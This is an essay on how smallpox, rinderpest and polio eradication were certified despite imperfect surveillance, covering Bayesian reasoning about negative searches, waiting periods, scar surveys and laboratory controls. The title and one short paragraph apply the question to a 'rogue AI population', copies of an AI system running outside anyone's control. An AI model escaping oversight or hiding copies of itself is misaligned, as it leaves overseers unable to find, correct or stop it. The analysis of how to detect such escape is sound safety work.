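# Certifying eradication when surveillance is imperfect: smallpox, rinderpest, polio and rogue AI

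## What it means to certify that a disease is gone

Eradication is the permanent worldwide end of an infection's natural transmission. Campaigns have eradicated two diseases, smallpox in people and rinderpest in cattle and buffalo. The polio campaign has ended natural transmission of two of the virus's three types. Each time, an organization had to declare publicly that the virus or virus type no longer circulated anywhere, which nobody can observe directly. Doctors may see no cases because the virus is gone, or because the few remaining cases are in places no doctor visits.

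Certification is a formal finding by an independent body, based on documented evidence, that transmission has ended. Governments needed such a finding for smallpox because they wanted to stop vaccinating whole populations and stop requiring vaccination of travellers, but would do neither until their own health officials believed the disease was gone. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the campaign's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, gives this as the reason the World Health Organization (WHO) chose assessors with no tie to WHO or the country under review.

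Specialists used the word "eradication" loosely for decades. Some meant the extinction of a germ, others an end to transmission in one area. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle set out the scale that a workshop discussed in March 1997. The lowest level is control, which reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level. Elimination brings a disease, or the infection behind it, to zero in a defined area, where health services must keep working to prevent its return. Eradication brings the infection to zero worldwide, so that this work can stop. Extinction means that the germ no longer exists even in a laboratory. Dowdle gave smallpox as his example of eradication but had no example of extinction.

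Surveillance is the ongoing effort to find an infection through clinics that report suspicious cases, laboratories that test samples, and teams that go from house to house. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting the infection if it is present. Debate over whether a disease is gone is mostly about this probability, which depends heavily on how the disease behaves.

### Three diseases

Smallpox spread from person to person in droplets during close contact, and sometimes on clothing or bedding. According to WHO's *Smallpox*, people fell ill 7–17 days after exposure and could infect others only once they had a fever. Two or three days into the illness, a rash broke out on the face and hands and then spread over the body. So anyone who could spread smallpox soon had a rash that neighbours could recognise. Up to 30% of patients died. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia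 on 26 October 1977. A Global Commission of independent scientists certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, accepted the finding on 8 May 1980.

Rinderpest was a viral disease that spread through close contact among cattle, buffalo and some related wild animals. Severe strains could kill most of a herd, but herders might mistake a mild strain for another illness. *Declaration of global freedom from rinderpest* (2013), published by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), dates the last registered outbreak to 2001 and the last use of vaccine to 2006. Veterinary services kept looking for sick animals and also tested blood for antibodies, which can remain after an infection. They found no evidence of circulating virus. The World Organisation for Animal Health (then known as OIE) recognised the world as free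 of rinderpest at its session of 22–27 May 2011, and FAO's member states adopted their own declaration that June.

Polio is much harder to see. The virus spreads mainly from one person's stool to another's mouth, multiplies in the intestine and can then invade the nervous system and cause paralysis, according to WHO's description, which IANS repeated in *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026). Most infected children never look ill but still shed virus that can infect others, so health services test sewage as well as looking for paralysed children. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 52 cases of wild polio worldwide in 2025 and 760 detections from other sources. It lists three such detections in Germany, the latest in October 2025, and no cases there.

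The polio programme certifies the eradication of each of the three types of wild poliovirus separately. Rotary's *Polio Position 07 October 2025* (2025) dates the declaration for type 2 to 20 September 2015 and the one for type 3 to 24 October 2019. Type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases by the start of November 2026, double its total for 2025, as VOA reported in *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026). Pakistan confirmed its twelfth case of 2026 in early December, after 31 in 2025, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). Together, the two counts exceed the world total for 2025. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025) still gave 2027 as the target for both interrupting type 1 and certifying its eradication.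 That target now looks out of reach, because certification requires a period of months without cases, and that period can't begin while cases are still occurring.

The 2015 declaration that type 2 poliovirus had been eradicated covered only the wild virus, and vaccine-derived type 2 strains still paralyse children. The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live virus, which can regain the ability to paralyse if it spreads for long enough among unvaccinated children. GPEI's *Polio this week* (2026), the bulletin of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, lists 64 cases from vaccine-derived type 2 strains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone between January and early October 2026.

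### Why the end of illness could stand for the end of smallpox

For smallpox, WHO defined eradication by the absence of illness. An early definition, in a 1962 report by WHO's Director-General, counted a country as free of smallpox when three years had passed without a case after a satisfactory vaccination programme. In 1967 a scientific group based the test on transmission of the virus instead of on the vaccination programme. In 1971 the WHO Expert Committee on Smallpox Eradication restated the result in the form that every later commission used, defining eradication as "the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola virus", the smallpox virus. Clinical illness is illness that a patient or a health worker can notice. The committee held that if nobody had it, one could treat naturally occurring smallpox as absent.

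Concluding that nobody is infected because nobody is visibly ill is a bold step. It fails for most infections, because a virus can survive in several ways without causing visible illness. The committee could draw this conclusion about smallpox because the variola virus could not survive in any of those ways.

One way is an animal reservoir, a population of animals in which the germ persists and from which it can return to people. The Rockefeller Foundation's health commission nominated yellow fever for global eradication in 1915, but by the mid-1930s researchers had realised that animals also carried the virus. Even zero human cases would not have meant that the virus was gone, and health authorities dropped the goal. Nobody had found such a reservoir for smallpox.

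A virus can also go undetected in subclinical infections, which cause no noticeable illness. If people with these infections infect others, the virus can spread through a town without a single patient, as happens with polio. Subclinical smallpox did occur, but it was rare, and *Smallpox and Its Eradication* reports that the programme found it did not lead to further transmission. The committee therefore had to claim only that subclinical infections did not spread the virus, not that they never happened.

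A disease can also return from latent infections, in which the germ stays in the body without causing illness and may become active again years later. Tuberculosis can be latent, so a country with no current patients could have new ones next year without importing the germ. Smallpox did not pose this problem because survivors did not continue to carry the virus.

Because all three routes were closed, the virus could be found by looking for sick people. The same criterion would be useless for tuberculosis, or for plague, which lives in rodents. The committee still required surveillance good enough to find clinical cases, continued for at least two years after the last known case, because an absence of reports means nothing if cases go unreported. It also ruled that "eradication" could apply only to a continent or the whole world, because smallpox crossed borders easily. For single countries,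 the programme came to use "elimination" or "interrupted transmission" instead.

Men who ran the programme wrote *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) criticises the book for using WHO's archives selectively and for crediting mainly WHO's own people. This is a reason to be careful with its judgements about who achieved what, and perhaps about how well the searches went. It gives less reason to doubt that variola had no animal reservoir or latent form of any importance, since either should have produced natural cases at some point after 1977, and none is known.

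### Virus in freezers

The fourth way a virus can survive is in laboratory freezers, where variola was kept and made nobody ill. Some experts had urged that eradication should include destroying every stock, an aim that *Smallpox and Its Eradication* calls "impracticable and unenforceable". The programme declined because no one could check every freezer in every laboratory. Field teams could check whether people were still catching smallpox from each other, so the goal became ending transmission between people, and the stocks became a separate problem for governments to manage.

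A smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England, tested this distinction in August and September 1978, ten months after the Somali case. The outbreak was connected with experimental work on variola in a university laboratory. The United Kingdom had been free of endemic smallpox since 1934. The 1971 definition already made an exception for well-defined and contained importations, meaning cases that travellers brought into a country free of the disease. The Global Commission put Birmingham in the same class, and certification went ahead.

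Excluding laboratory outbreaks from the definition of eradication is defensible, though the objection that this rigs the definition to succeed has some force. The exception was written seven years before the Birmingham outbreak. It also suits the decision that depended on certification, which was whether the world could stop routine vaccination. That depended on whether smallpox was still spreading from person to person somewhere, because health workers can contain a leak from a known laboratory without vaccinating every child in the world.

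In a harder case, WHO learned only in 1984, four years after the declaration, that variolators had started outbreaks in China in the mid-1960s. Variolators were practitioners who deliberately infected people with material from smallpox patients to make them immune. The official history suggests treating these outbreaks like a laboratory accident. That is reasonable under the definition of eradication, since the outbreaks had ended long before. But the case raises some doubt about the evidence for certification, because the variolators were a source of smallpox outside any laboratory and the certifiers did not know about the outbreaks they had caused.

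The Assembly's wording in 1980 reflects the difference between what the commission could check and what it could not. The first conclusion, stated without qualification, was that smallpox had been eradicated throughout the world. The second was weaker, that there was "no evidence" smallpox would return as an endemic disease. The variola virus still exists in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO's member states decided in 1996 that the remaining stocks should be destroyed in June 1999, but they let the date pass. WHO sent inspectors to the American laboratory as recently as April 2026. The rinderpest declarations also announced freedom from the disease and, in the same resolutions, called for governments to lock up or destroy the virus that laboratories still held.

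### What a search that finds nothing is worth

The reasoning behind all of these declarations has a simple mathematical core. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that the infection is absent. Let S be the sensitivity of the search. If the infection is absent, the search finds nothing (assuming that laboratories weed out false alarms). If the infection is present, the search still finds nothing with probability 1 − S. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

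P(absent | nothing detected) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − S))

The left side reads "the probability that the infection is absent, given that the search detected nothing".

Suppose 500 of 1,000 regions are free of the disease, so p = 0.5. A search with S = 0.95 finds the disease in 475 of the 500 infected regions and misses it in 25. It also finds nothing in the 500 free regions, so 525 regions have a clean result. Of these, 500 are free, so the probability that a region with a clean result is free is about 0.95. If S = 0, because the teams never visit the regions, all 1,000 have clean results and the probability is 0.5, the same as before the search.

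The answer also depends on where one starts:

| Prior probability of absence (p) | S = 0 | S = 0.5 | S = 0.95 | S = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

A sceptic who starts at 0.1 and an optimist who starts at 0.9 remain far apart after a mediocre search and end up fairly close after an excellent one. Nobody reaches 1 unless S is exactly 1 or they were certain to begin with, so issuing any certificate means deciding how much doubt to tolerate.

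Repeating the search helps if the searches fail independently. Five independent searches that each have an even chance of finding the disease will all miss it only once in 32 times, which raises the chance of detection from p = 0.5 to about 0.97. But if all five miss the same district because the same militia closes the same road, the fifth clean result adds nothing to the first. Years without a case can be very weak evidence for the same reason.

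S also depends on what is being searched for and how. House-to-house visits that ask about rashes could have a high S for smallpox. Watching for paralysed children can miss a lot of polio infection. When WHO's emergency committee met in October 2025, Karachi had reported no wild polio cases that year, but its sewage kept testing positive. Any search for sick people has an S of zero for a vial of variola in an unlisted freezer, so the formula returns the same p that was put in, whether the search lasts two years or fifty. WHO chose to certify only that transmission had ended, a claim for which S could be high.

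The same question arises for a rogue AI population: copies of an AI system that run, or could run, outside anyone's control. Running copies use computing power and usually a network, but a stored copy may be as hard to detect as a frozen virus. If people search for such a population and find nothing, what must they know about their search to say that the population is gone?

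## How long without a case is long enough

The smallpox, rinderpest and polio programmes all set waiting periods, minimum times without a detection before they would consider certification. Time without a case is evidence of eradication because these viruses survive in a population only by infecting new hosts. The smallpox virus could not persist in an animal or in a recovered patient, so each chain of infection ended unless a patient infected somebody else while still ill. Every new patient was another chance for a nurse, teacher or neighbour to notice the rash. If smallpox had kept spreading for two years after the last known case, dozens of people would have fallen ill one after another without any report reaching the programme. Health workers could easily have missed one patient, but they would have been much less likely to miss fifty in a row unless nobody was looking.

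John Wickett wrote in WHO's magazine in 1984 that smallpox had to pass to a new person at least every three weeks or die out, so even the sparsest possible chain of infection would produce almost 20 cases a year.

### The arithmetic of a silent chain

Call the time from one person's illness to the illness of the person they infect a generation, and suppose it lasts two weeks. Suppose also that the chain is as thin as it can be, with one case in each generation. If d is the probability that surveillance detects any one case, the probability that it detects none in n generations is:

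P(nothing detected | still spreading) = (1 − d)ⁿ

Two years is 104 weeks, or 52 generations. If health workers detect only 5% of cases, the chance that they miss the whole chain in that time is 0.95⁵², or about 7%, so they still have about a 93% chance of finding it. If they detect 10% of cases, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.4%.

| Chance of detecting each case | Silent for 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
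|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59% | 35% | 21% | 4% |
| 5% | 26% | 7% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.03% | nearly 0 |

These figures are the probability of detecting no cases if smallpox is still spreading, not the probability that it is still spreading. They correspond to 1 − S in the formula for a search that finds nothing. Someone who initially thought smallpox was equally likely to be present or absent should, after two years with no detected cases at 5% detection, put the chance that it remains at about 6%. A sceptic who initially thought there was only a 10% chance that it was absent should still put the chance that it remains at about 38%.

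The calculation assumes one case per generation, the minimum for an unbroken chain. Real outbreaks usually had more, and every extra case makes it less likely that none is detected. With two cases per generation and 5% detection, the chance of detecting none in two years is about 0.5%. Longer generations raise that chance. With Wickett's three weeks, only about 35 generations fit into two years, and the chance for one case per generation rises from 7% to 17%.

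Like the sum for five repeated searches, the calculation also assumes that detections are independent, and it can greatly understate the chance of missing a chain if they are not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chain is in a district that no health worker ever enters, and that surveillance detects 10% of cases everywhere else. After two years, the chance of having detected no cases is a little over 10%, rather than 0.4%. Waiting longer can make up for the low detection rate elsewhere, but the chance will still be about 10% after six years or sixty, because nobody is in that district to notice the later cases either.

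*Smallpox and Its Eradication* answers this objection for smallpox. In remote, thinly populated places, the virus would soon run out of people who had neither had the disease nor been vaccinated. Towns have enough people to sustain transmission, but large numbers of cases there could not go unnoticed. Both points are sound, and together they rule out most of the places where the virus might persist undetected. They are weaker for a populous area that outsiders cannot enter, for instance because of war. There the virus has enough people to infect, and residents may know about cases but be unable to report them.

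### How smallpox came to have a two-year rule

Nobody seems to have derived the smallpox waiting period from a calculation like this one. Its history begins with the Pan American Health Organization's campaign to rid the Americas of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries urban yellow fever. The organization drew up its first certification procedure in 1954. The final version required at least one year without the mosquito and three surveys during that year, the last with the organization's own technical staff taking part.

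WHO's malaria programme, which began in 1955, required a country to go three consecutive years without evidence of transmission, the last two of them without general measures against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The second condition made the lack of evidence more informative, because any remaining parasites would have had a chance to spread, and an increase in cases would have revealed them.

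In 1962 WHO's Director-General proposed a period of three years without a case for smallpox, probably copying malaria, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. The scientific group that redefined eradication in 1967 shortened the period to two years after the last known case "without much discussion". *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, written by people who had run the programme, calls the choice of two years "arbitrary".

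By 1971, the Expert Committee had some experience to support a two-year wait. It wrote that in every country with reasonably effective surveillance, teams could find the remaining pockets of smallpox within 12 months after transmission seemed to have stopped. Two years was therefore about twice as long as experience called for. This evidence had a weakness at the time because the programme was only four years old, so a pocket that could stay hidden for three or four years would not yet have turned up. No such pocket has come to light in the decades since, which has removed that doubt.

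In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks between 10 and 34 weeks after they thought transmission had ended. The longest gap was about a third of the two-year period. Thirty-four weeks is 17 generations of infection, and a chain of single cases would have about a 42% chance of going undetected that long if teams detected 5% of cases, 17% if they detected 10%, and 2% if they detected 20%. Bad luck may explain part of this gap, since it was the longest of several, but it suggests that detection rates of 5% or 10% are not absurdly pessimistic for the places where surveillance worked least well. After these outbreaks, countries with ongoing campaigns strengthened their surveillance.

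Surveillance quality could also change within a single waiting period. Indonesia had its last case in January 1972, and an international commission arrived in April 1974. *Certification by International Commissions*, the next chapter of the same history, reports that Indonesian health offices submitted roughly 20% of their required weekly smallpox reports in 1972 and 50% in 1974. A week with no reported cases was therefore better evidence that smallpox was gone near the end of the wait than at the beginning, although every week counted equally towards the two years.

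After smallpox had gone from the Indian subcontinent, WHO's Smallpox Eradication unit came to believe that one year without a case would be enough in countries that kept up active surveillance after a vigorous campaign. Halving the wait from two years, without raising the risk of missing smallpox that is still spreading, requires surveillance nearly twice as good. One year at a detection rate of 19% carries the same risk as two years at 10%. India and Bangladesh searched even more intensively after their last cases than they had during the campaign, so the unit may well have been right. It kept to two years anyway, for extra assurance. The commission for the Horn of Africa certified that region on 26 October 1979, two years to the day after the last endemic case in Somalia.

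### Six years in western Africa

In western Africa, by contrast, the wait was very long and surveillance was weak for most of it. The region's last known case was in Nigeria in the spring of 1970 (the official history gives April in one chapter and May in another). Under the two-year rule, a commission could have visited in 1972. But the 1971 definition applied eradication only to whole continents, and other African countries still had smallpox. By 1975 the disease seemed to survive only in the Horn of Africa, and WHO decided to certify the rest of the continent in groups of countries, starting with 15 in the west.

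By then, according to *Certification by International Commissions*, staff had moved to other jobs and records were scattered or lost. Surveillance had been intensive for about two years after the last case, with American support, but declined sharply when that support ended in 1972. Between January 1972 and April 1976, the 15 countries, with about 122 million people, sent 75 specimens from suspected cases to WHO's collaborating laboratory in Atlanta, whereas laboratories had tested more than 1,700 specimens for Indonesia alone between 1971 and 1973.

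Western Africa had, however, gone a long time without a reported case. If health workers detected only 2% of cases, a chain of transmission would escape notice for two years about 35% of the time, but for six years only about 4% of the time. D. A. Henderson, who headed the Smallpox Eradication unit, made the same argument without the formula in a 1976 memorandum. For smallpox to have persisted for four years, he wrote, a large number of people over a fairly large area would have had to fall ill, and two-thirds of them would still have facial scars. A child whose case went unreported in 1973 could therefore still be identified by pockmarks in 1975. Survey teams examined 6.5 million people and found no pockmarks on any child under six.

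The commission also needed some reason to think that the detection rate was above zero. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* notes that in the same health services, local staff had learned of outbreaks of Lassa fever and Ebola within six months, and central authorities within twelve. The book argues that officials would therefore have known of any smallpox within a year, which made six years "a very large safety margin".

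The Ebola example must be hindsight, because the commission certified western Africa on 15 April 1976 and doctors first identified Ebola later that year, during outbreaks in Zaire and Sudan. Neither country was among the 15 countries certified. Lassa fever is a fairer comparison, though it spreads differently from smallpox and often kills patients in hospital, where staff are likely to notice. Monkeypox is the best comparison because it looks like smallpox. Health workers in four of the certified countries had found eight human cases since 1970, all in remote areas.

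The calculation, however, covers only a chain of transmission that had continued unbroken since 1970. If a traveller had brought smallpox into western Africa in 1975, there would have been only a year to detect it, under the weaker surveillance of the later years. The commission relied on geography to address that risk. Ethiopia, the only African country where smallpox was still endemic when WHO planned the certification in February 1975, was 1,500 kilometres away, and few people travelled between the two areas.

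### Polio's three years, and the change in 2022

Most polio infections cause no visible illness, so the virus can pass through many children before it paralyses one. A month without a paralysed child is therefore much weaker evidence that the virus is gone than a month without a smallpox rash. This is a reason for the polio programme to wait longer than the smallpox programme did, and until 2022 it did so. Each WHO region had to show three years without detecting wild poliovirus from any source, including sewage.

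The three-year period for polio was also largely inherited. The Americas were the first region to be certified, and the other regions followed their criteria. According to the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication's *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission* (2022), the three years came from experience with smallpox, with an allowance for infections that do not paralyse. The report says there was "little scientific basis" for the number, although later modelling indicated that it was probably about right. No one had tested it separately for each of the three types of wild poliovirus, which differ in how many infections occur for each case of paralysis.

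In 2021 the commission began a review, and an expert group asked three teams of modellers to work independently on Afghanistan and Pakistan. Their results suggested that less than three years could be justified if surveillance was good enough. The group voted unanimously to drop the fixed period and proposed that the commission instead review surveillance about every six months until it was highly confident that transmission had stopped. The commission accepted this advice in June 2022 but added a minimum, recommending a flexible period of "not less than two years" without a detection. Any wait beyond that depends on the quality of surveillance, on groups that surveillance reaches poorly, and on genetic analysis of the last known chains of transmission.

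The programme made the change because it could now detect poliovirus by means other than looking for paralysis. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* cites advances in genetic analysis and the spread of sewage sampling, which was not used when the Americas were certified. In the calculation above, the programme had raised d and could therefore accept a smaller n.

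| Target | Minimum time without a detection | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Aedes aegypti* mosquito | 1 year | Three surveys during the year |
| Malaria | 3 years | No general mosquito control in the last two |
| Smallpox, 1962 definition | 3 years | Counted from the end of a satisfactory vaccination programme |
| Smallpox, from 1967 | 2 years | Effective surveillance |
| Rinderpest | Varied, because countries gained recognition in stages | The world declaration came about ten years after the last registered outbreak |
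| Wild polio, until 2022 | 3 years | Surveillance of paralysed children that met set standards |
| Wild polio, since June 2022 | Flexible, at least 2 years | Surveillance quality, poorly reached groups, genetic analysis of the last chains |

The numbers in the middle column do not follow the biology closely. Smallpox was easy to see and polio is not, yet both now have the same two-year minimum. That is defensible only if polio certification depends mainly on the conditions in the last column, and a commission that treated two years as sufficient on its own would be misusing the rule. There is some reason to worry that this could happen, because a date is much easier to put in a plan than a judgement about surveillance. In October 2024, the polio programme's oversight board moved its targets for type 1 to interruption by the end of 2025 and certification by the end of 2027, exactly two years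 apart. The commission complained in its *Summary Report from the Twenty-sixth Meeting of the Global Commission* (2025) that nobody had consulted it about the certification dates.

The same report shows that polio can return to an area after a year without detections. Some of Pakistan's core reservoirs, where the virus has historically persisted, went nearly 13 months without a detection while low-level transmission continued in parts of southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Transmission then resumed in the reservoirs. The virus may have been absent from them during those months, but it could have returned from places where it was still circulating. A period without detections therefore has to cover the whole area within which the virus moves, in this case Afghanistan and Pakistan together. The programme also had to restart the three-year count in Africa, the only one of the five certified regions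 where a count was restarted after it had begun.

Imported cases are treated differently. Malawi reported a case of wild polio in 2021, after Africa's certification, and Mozambique reported one in 2022, apparently from the same importation. The commission treated this as an outbreak to be handled through the normal response procedures, much as the smallpox definition excluded contained importations.

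For type 1, the two years have not begun. In November 2025, the polio commission concluded that transmission was "highly unlikely" to be interrupted by the end of 2026. Even if it were, certification could not follow before 2029, which fits the two-year minimum (*Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, when Pakistan had recorded three cases for the year and Afghanistan seven, WHO's regional director saw a genuine opportunity to interrupt transmission (Gulf News, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*, 2026).

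That meeting also heard that a border closure had stopped Afghanistan from sending stool and sewage samples to the reference laboratory in Islamabad since 12 October 2025, and that untested samples were piling up. Waiting longer cannot solve this problem by itself, because weeks without a positive result are not evidence that the virus is absent when the samples have not been tested. The programme must clear the backlog before it can count those weeks towards the two years.

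## Searching for hidden cases and testing the searchers

In 1971 an American epidemiologist saw people with smallpox in a television news film about the Salt Lake refugee camp in West Bengal. The camp had serious outbreaks, and neither the Indian government nor WHO knew about them. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* gives this as one example of why the programme never treated a lack of reports as proof that a country was free of smallpox. Health workers had to search for cases, and somebody had to check that they had searched properly.

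### Where the teams went

Most countries sent out mobile teams, which usually aimed to visit communities covering at least 20–25% of the population. They favoured towns and larger villages, especially those with a primary school or a health post, because people came there from a wide area and might have heard of a case. Planners reasoned that if smallpox persisted among nomads or in small villages, it would eventually reach a larger place.

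An outbreak that died out in the countryside could escape such a survey, so teams also visited riskier places, including border areas, districts with poor health services, and villages where people had reportedly died of chickenpox, since a severe case might really have been smallpox. Teams also went back to the sites of the last known outbreaks. If every patient they heard about there was already in the records, surveillance had worked well at the end of the campaign. *The Completion of Global Certification*, a later chapter of the same history, reports that in Ethiopia, where 99 districts had had smallpox since 1971, teams returned to the last outbreaks in 64 of them and found two unrecorded outbreaks. Both had happened before the country's last known case in August 1976, so they didn't change that date, but they showed that a campaign with about a thousand staff could miss whole outbreaks.

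The last countries to have smallpox (Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Somalia) searched house to house several times. They used enough people to finish each search in three to four weeks, so patients had little time to recover or move away before a team arrived. The searches could still miss families who were out, so in Somalia searchers left a reward poster or a written message on the door of an empty hut and asked about nomadic groups at watering points.

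Before 1973, vaccinators and health officials in India sometimes concealed smallpox cases and vaccinated the neighbours, hoping the outbreak would subside. *Certification by International Commissions* explains that India therefore required, from January 1976, a laboratory specimen from every outbreak of blistering disease that staff had tried to contain, even if they had done so by mistake. Vaccinating a whole neighbourhood was harder to hide than a patient.

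### What scars could show

A search for sick people finds only cases from the past few weeks, whereas scars can reveal cases from years before, as Henderson argued for western Africa. Searching for scars works better for variola major, the severe form of smallpox, which left permanent facial pockmarks on about 70% of survivors in Asia and a slightly smaller share in some parts of Africa. Variola minor, the mild form, rarely scarred anyone.

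Survey teams counted a person as a probable past case of smallpox if the person's face had five or more depressed scars, each at least 2 millimetres across at the base. Chickenpox can also leave scars, but seldom as many as five on one face. The teams then asked when the person had been ill. Most villagers could remember precisely, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. If an illness was more recent than the last reported case, surveillance had missed it.

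In Bangladesh, teams examined 465,892 people under 20 in the second half of 1976. They found 417 with smallpox scars from 1972, 329 from 1973, 139 from 1974, 54 from 1975 and none from 1976. The country's last reported case was in October 1975, which is consistent with the scar counts.

These numbers also give a rough idea of how many cases the authorities missed. The survey covered about 1% of the age group, so the 417 people scarred by smallpox in 1972 imply about 42,000 nationwide. The authorities reported 10,754 cases that year, at all ages. For 1975, the survey implies about 5,400 scarred people, compared with 13,798 reported cases. The estimates are imprecise and some people will have got the year wrong, but surveillance seems to have missed most cases in 1972 and far fewer by 1975.

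Scars could provide some evidence about places the programme couldn't enter. WHO had little information about smallpox in China, so its staff asked travellers to look for people with pockmarked faces there and estimate their ages. About 15 reports came back, and every scarred person was an adult. In 1975 P. N. Shrestha, who directed Nepal's smallpox programme, examined 2,350 Tibetan refugees and found 43 with pockmarks. None of the 43 was under 14, and none remembered having smallpox after 1961. Fifteen reports are very weak evidence about a quarter of the world's population, and the Global Commission did not certify China until a WHO team had visited in 1979.

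The main evidence that transmission had stopped was the absence of scars on the youngest children, but children who caught smallpox in their first few years were less likely to keep visible scars. The western African teams also left out small, remote villages because reaching them would have taken too long.

### When finding nothing is suspicious

If a team reports no scars at all among 50,000 children, the children may never have had smallpox, or the team may not have looked at them closely enough.

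The western African surveys dealt with this by including children up to the age of 15. Some of them had been alive when smallpox was still common, so the teams should have found old scars, and a team that found none was suspect. The scars were an internal control that tested each team's training and care in the same classrooms, and on the same day, as the real search.

The teams found more than 8,000 scarred people of primary-school age or older in western Africa, which makes it much easier to believe their report of no scars on children under six. But about 80% of the scarred people were in Nigeria, so this internal control was far stronger there than elsewhere. In Mauritania, teams examined 63,382 children and found no scars, which makes the survey suspect under a strict reading of the rule. But the control is useful only where enough people have scars to be found. Mauritania had reported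 only 76 cases in 1966 and none in the next five years, and the teams saw only about one person in 22, so they could have done their work well and still met nobody with scars.

Burma's 1977 survey is harder to excuse. National teams examined 1.97 million children aged 5–14 and reported no pockmarks. An international commission then found pockmarks on 399 of about 58,000 people of all ages. *Certification by International Commissions* explains the difference partly by age, because only 14 of the 399 were under 14.

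This explains little of the difference. The commission found scars on 14 of about 34,000 children, or roughly one in 2,400. At that rate, the national teams should have found about 800 children with scars. The commission may have visited places that had had more smallpox than average, but even a rate one-twentieth as high would have given about 40. The chapter's other suggestion, that the national teams misunderstood what counted as a pockmark, is much more plausible. If so, the commission's 58,000 examinations were good evidence, but the national teams' 1.97 million were almost worthless. The commission still certified Burma because it found nobody who had caught smallpox after 1969 and was satisfied with the rest of the country's surveillance.

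Malawi reported what seemed to be its last smallpox case in December 1969. In April 1972 Ziaul Islam, a WHO epidemiologist, found 48 people with pockmarks in a remote part of the south. They had caught smallpox between April 1970 and February 1971. *Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*, another chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, reports that the outbreak had ended by itself without health staff detecting it.

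Smallpox had therefore continued for up to 14 months after the last reported case. The longest such gap in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria was 34 weeks, a little over half as long. Two years would still have been a long enough wait in Malawi, but with a smaller margin than those three countries suggest. The outbreak is also evidence against the assumption behind the area surveys, since smallpox spread in the countryside for most of a year without anyone who would report it finding out.

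A later team in the same area found a scarred girl and two other possible cases who said they had been infected in September 1972. Officials never established what these cases were, but eventually concluded that the dates were unreliable because people in this largely illiterate population were unsure of the year. They may well have been right. If so, the method has a problem, because villagers could also mistakenly date an illness to before the last known case. A child's age is safer evidence than memory, because a four-year-old can't have caught smallpox five years ago.

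### Searching for chickenpox instead

Pockmark surveys were of little use in Brazil, Ethiopia and Somalia, where only variola minor had occurred in recent years. Jezek and Hardjotanojo followed up patients in Somalia and found that only 7% had five or more facial scars a year after recovery, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. A survey there would have missed more than nine in ten past cases.

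The smallpox programme tested its surveillance by searching for chickenpox. Variola minor, the milder form of smallpox, looked much like chickenpox, so a health worker who heard about most chickenpox outbreaks would probably hear about smallpox too. Chickenpox was also still common everywhere, so if a district reported none for a year, its health workers had probably not been looking.

Health workers might find smallpox and record it as chickenpox, so they sent scabs or blister fluid to a laboratory. They were supposed to take a specimen from at least one patient in each outbreak, particularly where somebody had died. They also took specimens from people who had never had the smallpox vaccine and from those with an extensive rash that included the palms and soles. In 1976 the Indian state of Kerala seemed to have unusually many chickenpox deaths, especially among adults. Investigators confirmed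 that the disease was chickenpox.

WHO sent specimens to two reference laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow. The number they tested rose enormously as smallpox disappeared:

| Year | Specimens tested | Positive for smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 288 | 86 |
| 1975 | 778 | 170 |
| 1976 | 1,300 | 92 |
| 1977 | 3,766 | 270 |
| 1978 | 4,650 | 0 |
| 1979 | 4,280 | 0 |

None was positive after October 1977. About three-quarters of the specimens from the last two years came from Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia.

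A laboratory that reports thousands of negatives in a row may have stopped working properly. The main laboratory test for smallpox was to try to grow the virus on a chick embryo membrane. Chickenpox virus doesn't grow there, so a good chickenpox specimen and a ruined smallpox specimen would both test negative. To check for such failures, staff in Indonesia sometimes sent in samples containing vaccinia, the live virus used in smallpox vaccine, which also grows on the membrane. The laboratories recovered it seven times in 1972 and 1973.

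Electron microscopes provided another check, because they can show chickenpox virus directly. But in Malawi, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia, the laboratories saw it in only 136 of 528 specimens from patients whom doctors had diagnosed with chickenpox. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* attributes this to damage in transit, since the chickenpox virus has a fragile outer envelope. Smallpox virus is sturdier and should have survived the journey more often. The best evidence for that comes from Somalia, where 265 of the 879 specimens sent in 1977 were positive for smallpox. WHO's reference laboratories reported 2,720 negative specimens from Somalia over the next two years.

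### Rumours and rewards

Searchers visited only occasionally, so the programme also needed reports of cases between visits. In 1974 India began keeping rumour registers, which listed every case of smallpox and later every case of fever with a rash. Each entry gave the patient's name, age, village and whether they had a vaccination scar, and qualified staff had to investigate each case. WHO opened an international register in Geneva in 1978.

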